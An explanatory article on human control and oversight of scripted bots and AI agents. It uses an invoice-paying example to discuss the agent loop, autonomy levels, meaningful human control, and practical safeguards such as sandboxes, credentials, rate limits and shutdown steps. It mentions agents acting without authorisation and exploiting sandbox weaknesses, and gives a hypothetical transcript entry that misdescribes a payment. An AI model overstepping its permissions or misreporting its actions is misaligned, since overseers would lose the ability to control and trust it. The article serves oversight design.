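# Human control of software bots and AI agents, in theory and in practice

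## Scripted bots and AI agents

A software bot is a program that carries out tasks without a person performing each step. Bots index web pages for search engines, send appointment reminders, trade shares and write other software. Many are scripted bots, meaning a programmer fixed every response to an input before the bot ran. In AI agents, which are newer, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) chooses the next action towards a goal somebody gave it, and ordinary software carries out the action.

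Controlling either kind of bot means at least being able to start, steer, limit and stop it. How people can do this depends on how the bot selects its next action. Paying supplier invoices, a routine office task, illustrates the difference between the two kinds.

### A script that pays invoices

Suppose a company writes a script for its accounts department. The script runs whenever an invoice arrives. If the invoice matches a purchase order on file and is for less than $1,000, the script pays it. Otherwise, it forwards the invoice to a clerk.

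Computer scientists call this a condition-action rule. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, describes a family of "reactive" systems built from such rules. These systems have no internal model of the world and can act only in situations that somebody anticipated.

That limitation also makes the script easy to inspect. Two yes-or-no conditions give four possible cases, of which one ends in a payment and three go to the clerk. Ten conditions would give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, cases, which would be tedious for a person to check but easy for a second program. So the programmer can, in principle, list every response the script could make before it runs. People make all their decisions before the payment, when a finance manager sets the limit, a buyer raises the purchase order, and the programmer defines "match".

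Scripts still surprise people. In his 1960 essay *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote that a programmer must foresee all the alternatives, and that an unforeseen one halts the whole process until somebody extends the program. It is worse when the script carries on. Say a supplier sends the same invoice twice. If both copies match the order and are under the limit, the script pays both, because the unforeseen situation fits a case the programmer did list. Scripts can also have bugs, where the code differs from the rule its author had in mind. But given the same inputs and records, the script will pay twice again, so the programmer can find the gap and add a check for orders already paid.

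### The agent loop

Now the company replaces the script with an AI agent, and somebody in accounts types "settle this month's invoices". No one has written a rule that leads from an invoice to a payment. What the developers have written is a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the one behind Codex, the programming agent made by his employer, OpenAI. Applied to invoices, the same cycle would go like this:

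1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt, the text that the model will receive. It holds standing instructions, a description of each available tool, some facts about the surroundings and the user's request. The tools here might be searching the mailbox, opening a purchase order, sending a message and making a payment.
2. The model produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, meaning one action through other software. The request names a tool and supplies its details: search the mailbox, say, for invoices dated this month.
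3. The harness executes the call. The model only produces output, and cannot by itself open a mailbox or move money.
4. The harness adds the result (fourteen invoices) to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which produces the next request.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message in place of a tool call, perhaps "I paid thirteen invoices and have a question about one". Control then returns to the user.

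A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin notes, and each one lengthens the prompt. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version when it gets too long, and the model bases its later choices on that version. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop, guided by feedback from their surroundings. It adds that developers often include a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

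Twelve of the fourteen invoices are routine. The thirteenth is for $640, but the order was for $600. The script would have sent it to the clerk. The agent might pay $640 because the difference looks like a delivery charge, or it might pay $600, write to the supplier or ask the user. The fourteenth came with an email giving new bank details, which could be genuine or fraudulent. Even "this month's" is ambiguous, since an invoice has both an issue date and a due date. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that sets a bot running and decides what it may access, chose the goal, the tools and the account the money comes from, and left the remaining decisions to the model.

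A programmer could list the script's behaviour in advance, but the agent can act in too many different ways. With four tools and twenty tool calls, there are 4²⁰ possible orders in which to use them, about a trillion, not counting variations in the amounts, the recipients or the wording of the messages. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that nobody can list all the possible sequences and failures because developers deliberately build agents to be flexible across tasks without step-by-step instructions. The paper concludes that testing before release cannot be enough and that people have to judge an agent's actions while it runs.

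The argument holds for the model's choices but not for the harness. A line of code in the harness that refuses any payment above $1,000 is a condition-action rule like the ones in the old script. It holds whatever the model requests, provided that every payment has to go through it. The operator can therefore list some things the agent will be unable to do, even without being able to list what it will do. A sentence in the prompt asking the model not to pay more than $1,000 is much weaker, because it is one more piece of text that influences the model's output. Codex uses both methods. Its prompt describes the sandbox (an isolated area in which commands run) and gives instructions on when to ask the user for permission, while the sandbox itself restricts what commands can reach. According to Bolin, the sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user connects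 from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

### Where the two kinds meet

In practice, the line between script and agent is blurred. If the company's invoices arrive as scanned pages, a programmer might add a step to the script in which a language model reads the amount. The script's rule is still fixed, but one of its inputs now comes from a model, and a misread digit can cause a wrong payment. Anthropic calls such a system a workflow, in which models and tools follow code paths written in advance, and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps. Some workflows are close to being agents. In one type, which Anthropic calls routing, a model sorts each incoming item into a category and the code then sends it down the matching branch. The model influences what happens next, but only by choosing among branches a programmer wrote.

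Agents can also run on triggers, as scripts do. An operator can set the invoice agent to start every Friday night, with a page of written instructions in place of a typed request. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of tool calls made by agents running on the company's models, found that routine system monitoring during "heartbeat checks", which recur in a similar way, was among the most autonomous uses. Probably nobody is at a desk when the timer starts the invoice agent, and unlike a script, the agent has no fixed rule linking the trigger to its actions.

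The field has no agreed definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and compare current company definitions. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which, taken literally, includes the invoice script. Anthropic has used more than one definition. For its usage study, it counted any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent, which seems to include many of the workflows that its guide for developers excludes. Lassiter and Bent prefer to grade systems on five dimensions rather than sort them into categories: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. For human control, the most telling question is whether written code or a model picks the next action, and the answer can differ from step to step within a single product.

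### Autonomy and capability

Autonomy is how much a bot does without a person, and capability is how much it is able to do at all. Neither follows from the other, although people often speak as if one did. The invoice script has plenty of autonomy and almost no capability, since it pays bills all night with nobody watching but could not interpret a letter from a supplier. A very capable agent that has to ask a person before every tool call has little autonomy.

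*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) builds on this separation. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a design decision rather than a result of using a better model. Its scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. To show that autonomy is a design decision, the paper describes one example at all five levels, keeping the model, tools and request the same. The invoice agent can replace that example here.

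| Level and user's role | What the invoice agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests matches and drafts payments when asked | Plans and directs the whole job |
| 2. Collaborator | Takes on a share of the invoices | Edits the plan, takes over any task at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and runs the job, asks for preferences along the way | Comments, pauses the work, requests changes |
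| 4. Approver | Runs the job, stops only when stuck or before actions the user marked in advance | Approves, refuses, supplies passwords |
| 5. Observer | Settles everything alone | Reads the log, uses an emergency off-switch |

"Operator" at level 1 means a user who directs the work step by step, which is narrower than the person or organisation that sets a bot running. The user's control, shown in the right-hand column, shrinks faster than the level names suggest. From level 3 upwards the user may be unable to take over the work directly, and at level 5 a person who sees the agent paying a fraudster can only shut everything down. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they allow for it where the agent works in a closed environment or where someone can show that human intervention makes the results worse.

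Scales of this sort date back nearly fifty years. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how that work changes with the degree of automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is a method for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves. It traces the history of these scales from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, through later refinements in human-factors research and the levels of driving automation that carmakers use, and then adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues.

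However, a bot need not have a single fixed level. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) assigns a level to each task, according to who has the authority to carry out the task, break it into parts, start it, and change how the people and machines work together. Under this approach, the invoice agent might match invoices to orders by itself but only propose payments. A lower level also does not guarantee lower risk. Feng and colleagues say that an agent that can earn money by itself at level 5 is about as risky as one that needs one simple approval to do so at level 4.

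It is also unclear how an outsider could check an agent's autonomy level. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs an agent for impact and oversight without running the agent, which saves money and avoids accidents. Feng and colleagues reply that code does not capture how users and agents interact. They would run the agent alone on a set of tasks, then add human involvement one level at a time until it reaches a chosen success rate. But the result of this test also depends on the agent's capability. An agent that keeps failing alone will get a low autonomy level even if its developer built it to consult nobody, although an overseer would most want to know about such an agent.

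### In the loop and on the loop

Two older phrases describe a person's role while a bot runs. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's decision before it acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Some writers use the first phrase more broadly. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to any active part that people take in a system's operation, including giving feedback and labelling data, and they trace it to three traditions. In aviation, the person prevents harm; in debates over autonomous weapons, the person authorises a consequential act; and in machine learning, the person's responses help to train the model. The narrow sense is closest to the weapons tradition. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, uses a third phrase, "human-out-of-the-loop", for its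 highest level of autonomy.

The practical difference shows when the overseer, the person expected to watch a bot's work and step in, does nothing, perhaps because she is at lunch. If she is in the loop, the payments wait in a queue until she comes back, and the worst result is a late fee. If she is on the loop, the payments go out. She has a real chance to cancel a payment run that the harness holds for two hours, but if a transfer clears in seconds, she can only try to get the money back. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs like hers, which combine very high responsibility with "very little to do".

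Most real arrangements mix the two. The old script already put the clerk in the loop only for invoices that failed a condition. An agent at level 4 waits for approval only for actions its user marked in advance. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person overseeing an agent is often its user rather than a specialist. The person who wants the invoices paid by five o'clock also has to decide whether the new bank details look right.

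## What it means to control an automated system

### Operational control

Operational control is the ability to start, steer, limit and stop a system while it runs. Most people probably mean this when they ask whether anybody controls a machine. Engineers know how to provide it with buttons, settings and permissions, but a person with full operational control can still be unable to prevent harm.

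Suppose the person overseeing an agent that pays invoices has a working stop button. The agent is about to send money to a fraudster, but the log on her screen shows a payment to a familiar supplier. She can stop the agent, but she does not know that she should. If she pressed the button whenever she felt uneasy, she would delay many legitimate payments and catch the fraudulent one only by luck.

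In other cases, a system can be under control without anyone standing by to stop it. Suppose the old script runs overnight on a batch of ordinary invoices, and the finance manager who set its limit would have approved every payment herself. Nobody could have interrupted the script at three in the morning, but it would be odd to call it out of control. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) describes meaningful human control as covering such cases, where people control an autonomous system without being in operational control of it.

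### The debate on autonomous weapons

The term "meaningful human control" comes from arms control debates about autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, argued in a series of papers from 2013 onwards that states should keep meaningful human control over individual attacks.

A briefing for diplomats by Roff and Moyes (2016), *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, bases the demand for such control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person in the loop does not exercise control in any substantial sense if she simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation.

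Roff and Moyes then list what improves human control over any technology:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome she wants, the technology and the context.
- A person acts in time, and somebody or something can intervene in time.
- People answer for the results to a certain standard.

"In time" might mean picoseconds or days, depending on the technology and the harm it could do. Where a machine is faster than any person, they accept that another machine may have to intervene.

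They deliberately left the word "meaningful" undefined to leave room for negotiation. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* reports that Moyes has continued to present the term to diplomats as a starting point for commitments by states. It also reports that many states like the idea, but some influential ones, particularly the United States, fear it could invite scrutiny of their own armed forces. An open term helps start discussions but gives engineers very little guidance on what to build.

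### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the missing theory by turning to the much older question of when a person is responsible for her actions. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had proposed in 1998 that she is responsible only if she has "guidance control" over them. Their theory is compatibilist, meaning that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes.

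One of the two parts of guidance control is that the process leading to an action must be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that when there are strong reasons to act or not to act, the process recognises them and produces the right behaviour in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and agree that she ought to go out, but stay indoors because her reasons do not affect what she does.

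The process also has to be the agent's own. She has to believe, on appropriate evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for those effects. If she settles an important matter by tossing a coin, she is still responsible for the outcome, because she knowingly chose a random method. By contrast, a brainwashed person's behaviour may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons are somebody else's.

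Fischer and Ravizza's theory concerns what goes on inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it by treating a machine as part of the process through which people act. Control then depends on whether the whole arrangement of people and machines responds to reasons and belongs to someone. The machine can decide something by itself without ruling out control, since a person's habits and reflexes do that too.

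### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition requires a system under meaningful human control to be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software or machinery lie between a person and the effects. The system must also respond to the relevant facts, because a system that misrepresents the world will not reliably do what anyone has reason to want.

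The account takes its idea of responsiveness from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. For a bot that pays invoices, this yields two conditionals:

- If the company owed the money, the bot would pay it.
- If the company did not owe the money, the bot would not pay it.

A long record of correct payments does not establish the second conditional, since the system may never have received a false invoice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not demand perfection, and they allow for systems that work with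 probabilities. How reliable a system must be depends on the purpose.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn ownership into the tracing condition. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but people trace her responsibility back to her decision to drink. The tracing condition applies this idea to chains of people and machines. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do, what effects its use may have, and that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

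The invoice script easily meets the tracing condition, because the finance manager can read its rule and knows whom the director will hold responsible if it misfires. It meets the tracking condition only within a narrow range, and fails it when an invoice is a duplicate, because it pays the invoice even though the company does not owe the money.

An agent could have the opposite problem. Suppose its developer has shown through thorough testing that it notices duplicates, queries odd amounts and refuses forged bank details, but considers everything after the sale the customer's responsibility. The finance manager accepts responsibility for payments but thinks the agent still follows the old $1,000 rule. The agent tracks her reasons well, but nobody meets both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military version, in which programmers know a weapon's limits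 but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon.

They offer the two conditions as necessary for meaningful human control, and they do not claim that a controlled system is a good one. In one of their cases, a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon does what she has bad reasons to want. They conclude that it meets both conditions and that she is to blame.

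### What an overseer needs

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask more narrowly what the person watching a system needs in order to reduce its risks. They give four conditions, all of which that person must meet.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
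| Causal power | The power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The stop button is broken, or her organisation ignores her input by default |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk | She cannot tell what state the system is in or what her options would do |
| Self-control | The ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out | Watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders |
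| Fitting intentions | The intention to reduce risks, with due regard for other interests | She shares the prejudice that she should be removing from an admissions system |

The overseer with the misleading log had causal power but not epistemic access. How much of each an overseer needs depends on the job. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the fault. Neither needs perfect knowledge or lengthy deliberation. Sterz and colleagues count someone who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot would injure a worker, as acting with self-control.

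In their view, the first three rows of the table together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. The intentions matter because an overseer who lets a harmful decision through out of spite is fully responsible for it but protects nobody. Intentions can also go wrong without malice. A manager who has to pick the best candidates and also watch the hiring software for unfairness may find that the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

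The conditions also affect how people see their own role. In *Don't blame me*, a 2026 study of how decision support affects responsibility in human oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had a choice. These reports of how people felt do not settle who was responsible. But if an organisation adds a person to a process mainly to have someone answerable, that person may not feel answerable. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to job design and suggests that satisfying work may encourage fitting intentions, although designers cannot rule out bad ones.

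Control and oversight are therefore different, though writers distinguish them in different ways. Sterz and colleagues define oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence it. They don't count engineering decisions as oversight, even when the supervisor makes them. By that definition, nobody oversees the script running overnight, although it is under control. The woman with the misleading log does oversee the agent, but she doesn't control it.

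Verdiesen and colleagues used the terms almost the other way round in 2021. According to Calvert, they thought meaningful human control dealt mainly with one operator and one weapon, and proposed "comprehensive human oversight" as the broader idea. Their framework crosses three layers (technology, the people who work with it, and the institutions that govern both) with three phases (before, during and after deployment), giving nine components. Calvert replies that later work on meaningful human control already includes designers, regulators and institutions. The two sides seem to disagree more about the label than about who has to be involved.

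### From conditions to designs

An engineer told that a system must respond to "relevant moral reasons" may reasonably ask which reasons, and how a machine would recognise one. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) tries to answer these questions with four properties that a design team can work on. It illustrates the properties with two imagined systems, a partly automated car and software that scores job applicants from video interviews.

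**A moral operating domain.** Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want a similar specification of the situations in which a system ought to operate, and a way to keep it within them. What a system ought to do can differ from what it can do, just as a person can injure someone with a hammer but ought not to. For the hiring software, the domain would have to reflect the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves. They concede that people will disagree about the domain's boundary and that it will stay blurred.

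People and software need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. If a car's software has handed the steering back to the driver, but he believes the car is still steering, nobody is steering. In hiring, applicants, employers and software may each use a different definition of "teamwork".

People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over (ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility). A manager who signs off every recommendation without assessing the candidates has full authority but very little ability. An accounts clerk who is responsible for all payments but can cancel only those above $500 has more responsibility than authority.

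**Explicit links to people.** People who make decisions with moral consequences should know at the time that they are responsible for them, and it should be easy to find the human decisions that led to any outcome. This requires logging decisions about design, policy and use, as well as what the software did. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that they may be asking for more than the original tracing condition did, but they think it necessary because otherwise nobody could check whether that condition is met.

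From research on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, Calvert draws nine principles and a general map of who and what influences an autonomous system. The technology and its user are at the centre, perhaps with a remote supervisor. Designers, manufacturers, trainers and the physical surroundings are around them, and regulators and society are further out. The map also shows how control can improve over time. The user or the software may learn from experience, which Calvert calls proximal updating, or somebody at a distance may change the design or order new training, which he calls distal updating. He says the theory had lacked one of the nine principles, redundancy, which means building in safeguards for when something fails.

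The framework deals with tracing better than tracking. It turns tracing into a chain of people that a team can draw, checking at each link whether the person has the knowledge and ability to act. Calvert and colleagues have proposed a way to score it for automated cars. He admits that tracking is harder to capture. Somebody has to define and validate the relevant reasons separately for each system, and the paper does not cover how to make a machine respond to them, so a company could fill in the whole map and still not know whether its agent would pay a false invoice.

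### Whose reasons count

A company that runs an invoice agent may want to keep its cash for as long as possible. The clerk who uses the agent wants an empty inbox, and the suppliers want to be paid on time. The agent cannot satisfy all three, so its designer has to know whose reasons the agent should track.

In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 account, a system can be under meaningful human control even when it does not follow its operator, as long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people in the chain, such as designers or legislators. For example, an automated car should obey traffic law rather than its driver's own interpretation of it. But deciding whose reasons are relevant is a moral judgement, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that two people who agree on this condition may disagree about whether a given system meets it.

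*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges reasons on a scale of proximity, which makes the choices easier to see. A driver's wish to overtake is proximal, close to the operation of the car, while society's interest in safe roads is distal. The scale helps designers notice which reasons they have left out, though it does not rank them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track distal ones. An agent might do exactly what the clerk asks every time, yet gradually break the company's promise to pay small suppliers first.

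There is also a dispute about which kind of reason a system must track. The commander with the unlawful weapon passes the tracking condition because the weapon follows the reasons that move her. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* relays an argument that the system must instead track normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, rather than whatever motivates the person in charge. On that view, the commander's weapon is not under meaningful control.

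Each reading has a drawback. If a weapon that serves bad ends is by definition out of control, the commander has a partial excuse, although one could still blame her because she understood what the weapon would do. If any motive counts, "meaningful human control" gives the public little protection against the people who have it. The 2018 reading at least separates two questions an investigator needs to answer, whether someone was in control and whether she did wrong.

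Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that both tracking and tracing are challenged by cases where the reasons do not settle what to do. Suppose the company has only enough cash to pay a struggling supplier early or keep a reserve for wages, and there are good reasons for both. Neither choice would show that the agent responded to the reasons. A design team could make the agent stop and ask in these cases, but only if the agent can recognise them.

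### Whether somebody has to watch

Scholars of autonomous weapons have disagreed about whether a system that tracks the right reasons still needs live supervision. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell held that a person must decide to initiate each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda held that commanders can keep control without anyone involved at that stage, as long as they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon.

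Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that morally relevant control does not require a person to be nearby in space or time. Unlike him, they do not think existing procedures are enough, because a procedure can require a commander to understand a weapon without giving her that understanding. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to weigh before sending out an autonomous drone, including whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could deactivate it at once. A general who cannot judge these things does not have control, even if she has followed the procedure.

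A system needs less supervision when it can do less and its surroundings are more predictable. An automated car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane to itself. Calvert reports three policies for weapons, from Amoroso and Tamburrini, that also suit bots. People can confine a system to a limited area of operation ("boxed autonomy"), keep every critical decision for themselves ("denied autonomy"), or monitor it constantly and intervene when necessary ("supervised autonomy"). A payment limit in the harness is a form of boxed autonomy for the invoice agent. It makes supervision less urgent for large losses, but does not prevent a small payment to the wrong person.

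According to Calvert, Missy Cummings would have experts certify machines for the tasks they do better than people, instead of relying on human control during operation, because people make mistakes when they work with automation. Calvert answers that the certifier is also human and exercises control from a distance. That seems right, but in saying so Calvert concedes most of what Cummings wanted. If certification can count as meaningful human control, live supervision is one method among several, and the case for it depends on how well people can establish in advance what a system will do, which is much harder for an agent than for a short script.

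### Responsibility among many people

More people and companies contribute to an AI agent than to a script. One company trains the model, another may write the harness that runs it, others supply the tools, an operator chooses the permissions, and a user types the request. If the agent does something harmful, each of them can truthfully say that they did not decide on that action.

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reads the 2018 account as made for systems like these, which involve many people and require only some of them to meet the conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system to explain how responsibility moves along the chain. In a split-second emergency, the pilot should normally defer to the system, so he may have no real choice at that moment. But before he flies,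 he has a duty to check, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this, responsibility for a collision can trace back to that omission. If he did check and the fault lay in the design or maintenance, responsibility traces back to the people who failed there. Designers also have a duty not to make the pilot's check impossible or unduly difficult.

A person does not escape responsibility merely because she played an early or small part. Sterz and colleagues likewise allow several people to be fully responsible for the same risk, if each had the power, knowledge and self-control to reduce it. Their definition does not cover the responsibility of a group as such, although they say it could be adapted. If ten people each know a tenth of what was necessary and no one was in a position to know more, the tracing condition fails, and the 2018 account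 recognizes a responsibility gap. This gap has to be closed before the harm occurs, by giving at least one person the necessary knowledge and telling her that she will answer for the result.

An organisation could apply that remedy on paper by naming a junior employee. The ordering of ability, authority and responsibility guards against this, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explicitly warn against using people as scapegoats. Roff and Moyes add that accountability should extend beyond the person whose action was closest to the harm to the wider organisations that produce a system.

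### Whether "meaningful" is too vague to test

Critics have complained about the word "meaningful" from the start. CASSIS's *The many meanings of meaningful human control* summarises Scott Robbins's argument that the word could concern which people count, how much control each of them needs, whether people keep control over what is meaningful in life, or what they control, such as the training data, the inputs or the outputs. Two companies could therefore both claim meaningful human control over their agents and mean quite different things.

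Sterz and colleagues, who treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms, defend some vagueness in their definition. They argue that words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" have to stay general because a factory robot and an admissions system call for different amounts of knowledge and power. Effectiveness also comes in degrees, so an effective overseer is one who is effective enough for her setting. They do not say how much is enough. Such vagueness is acceptable in a definition, but a company deciding whether to switch on an agent needs someone to choose a threshold.

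People can test parts of the idea once they specify the setting. To test the two conditionals behind tracking, a tester can send the bot a genuine invoice, a duplicate and a forgery, and see whether its behaviour changes when it should. With an agent, she can only test a sample of cases, and she may miss a forgery that a criminal would think of.

Timing allows an even sharper test. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires that overseers, or their tools, be able to detect a problem and intervene in less time than the AI system takes to carry out any safety-relevant action. If an overseer needs forty minutes to notice a bad payment and five to cancel it, a harness that holds payments for two hours passes, and one that releases them after ten minutes fails. When the system is too fast, it must slow down or hold back its outputs until oversight can keep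 up. If losses have already occurred, it must halt, and it may resume only after its actions have been audited, the harm repaired and the design changed. A system can pass this test even if its overseer does not know what to look for, because the test only measures whether she has enough time.

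## How oversight of running software is maintained

An overseer needs the means to act as well as the time, and her organisation has to set up most of these means before the bot starts. Much of the advice on AI agents adapts what administrators already do with staff accounts and ordinary programs. In August 2026, after several incidents in which agents did things nobody had authorised, the UK government's adviser on computer security, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published interim advice for organisations that run highly autonomous agents. Turner describes it in detail in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The advice has no legal force, and the NCSC will eventually replace it with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

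### Before the bot starts

A bot needs an owner, a person or team accountable for what it does. The NCSC recommends that organisations name one for higher-risk uses. The owner of an invoice agent, for example, would write down what the agent may do, what is outside its job, and which "red lines" it must never cross, such as changing a supplier's bank details. The owner would also decide how much autonomy the job needs, which may be less than the product offers.

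The bot also needs its own account, even though the clerk's login already works everywhere. If the bot shares that login, it can do whatever the clerk can do, the bank's records do not show which of them made a payment, and nobody can lock out the bot without locking out the clerk. The NCSC advises giving each agent a unique identity, with only the permissions its task requires. Its credentials (the passwords, keys and logged-in sessions with which a program proves who it is) should expire as soon as is practical. Better still, a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the outside world, can add the credential to each request so that the agent never holds it.

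An agent's permissions can be narrower than its job title suggests. An opinion article in Gulf News notes that permission to review invoices need not include permission to release money or change bank details. A forged email can still fool an agent that has only the first permission, but the agent can at most recommend the wrong payment.

The NCSC wants every agent to run in a sandbox that blocks network connections by default and allows only those on a list. It grades network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside access, where the model runs on the organisation's own machines. An invoice agent that has to reach a mailbox and a bank cannot use the strictest level. The NCSC also warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in a sandbox, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of the settings.

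Limits on amounts and speed reduce the damage when the permissions turn out to be too generous. Suppose the harness refuses any payment above $1,000 and allows one every six minutes. If the overseer needs forty minutes to notice a bad payment and five to stop the agent, it can make at most eight bad payments, worth $8,000. Without the speed limit, an agent that pays every ten seconds could make 270 of them and lose $270,000. The worst loss is roughly:

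payment limit × payments per minute × minutes until the agent stops

The operator can set the first two numbers in advance, but the third depends on people. The formula holds only if the harness counts payments across all copies of the agent, since ten copies with separate allowances could lose ten times as much. It also leaves out harm the agent does without the payment tool, such as emailing the payroll to a stranger.

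### While the bot runs

An approval prompt makes an agent ask a person for permission before it takes an action the operator has selected. Selecting too many actions is expensive. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, against 20 to 25 per cent for the model's use of text. Pan, whose company sells software for such systems, would reserve human judgement for cases like suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new recipient. He suggests choosing these cases by the effect on customers, the value at risk, how easily someone can reverse the action, and how uncertain the agent's information is. By those criteria, the invoice with new bank details needs a prompt even if it is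 for $90.

The NCSC recommends that operators write approval requirements into the agent's instructions and also enforce them in software. It adds that operators may need to repeat important instructions during a long task, because the harness could drop them when it condenses the history. For example, an agent halfway through the month's invoices could lose the instruction "ask before paying a new account".

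Logs matter most for actions that nobody approved individually. The NCSC advises keeping the agent's transcript together with records from outside it, including access logs, proxy activity and network traffic, and making them available in near real time and afterwards. For example, the agent might write in its transcript that it "paid the usual supplier", while the proxy's record shows the account number it sent to the bank. Where possible, neither people nor the agent should be able to alter the logs.

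Somebody also has to respond to monitoring alerts. According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts is that staff should pause the activity unless responders establish within thirty minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default, although an agent that makes a payment every ten seconds could make 180 payments in that time. The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are watching, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

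### A shutdown, step by step

The NCSC says that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, but doing so takes several actions. Suppose the overseer realises that the invoice agent has accepted forged bank details and has just paid the forger. She would have to do roughly the following.

1. **Stop the process.** She halts the harness, so it starts no more tool calls. Other copies of the agent may still be running, and a timer may start a new one on Friday night.
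2. **Revoke its credentials.** The bank and the mail server now refuse requests from any copy that uses the agent's account. Some systems accept a credential until it expires, which is another reason to keep its lifetime short.
3. **Cut its access to the model.** A harness that is still running somewhere can no longer get a next action. The NCSC specifically advises being able to interrupt this connection and to restrict the network quickly.
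4. **Cancel work queued elsewhere.** She asks the bank to withdraw the payment, deletes emails waiting to go out, and removes jobs that the agent has handed to other programs.
5. **Undo what it did.** She tries to recover money that has already left, restores the supplier's correct bank details and tells anyone who received a false message.

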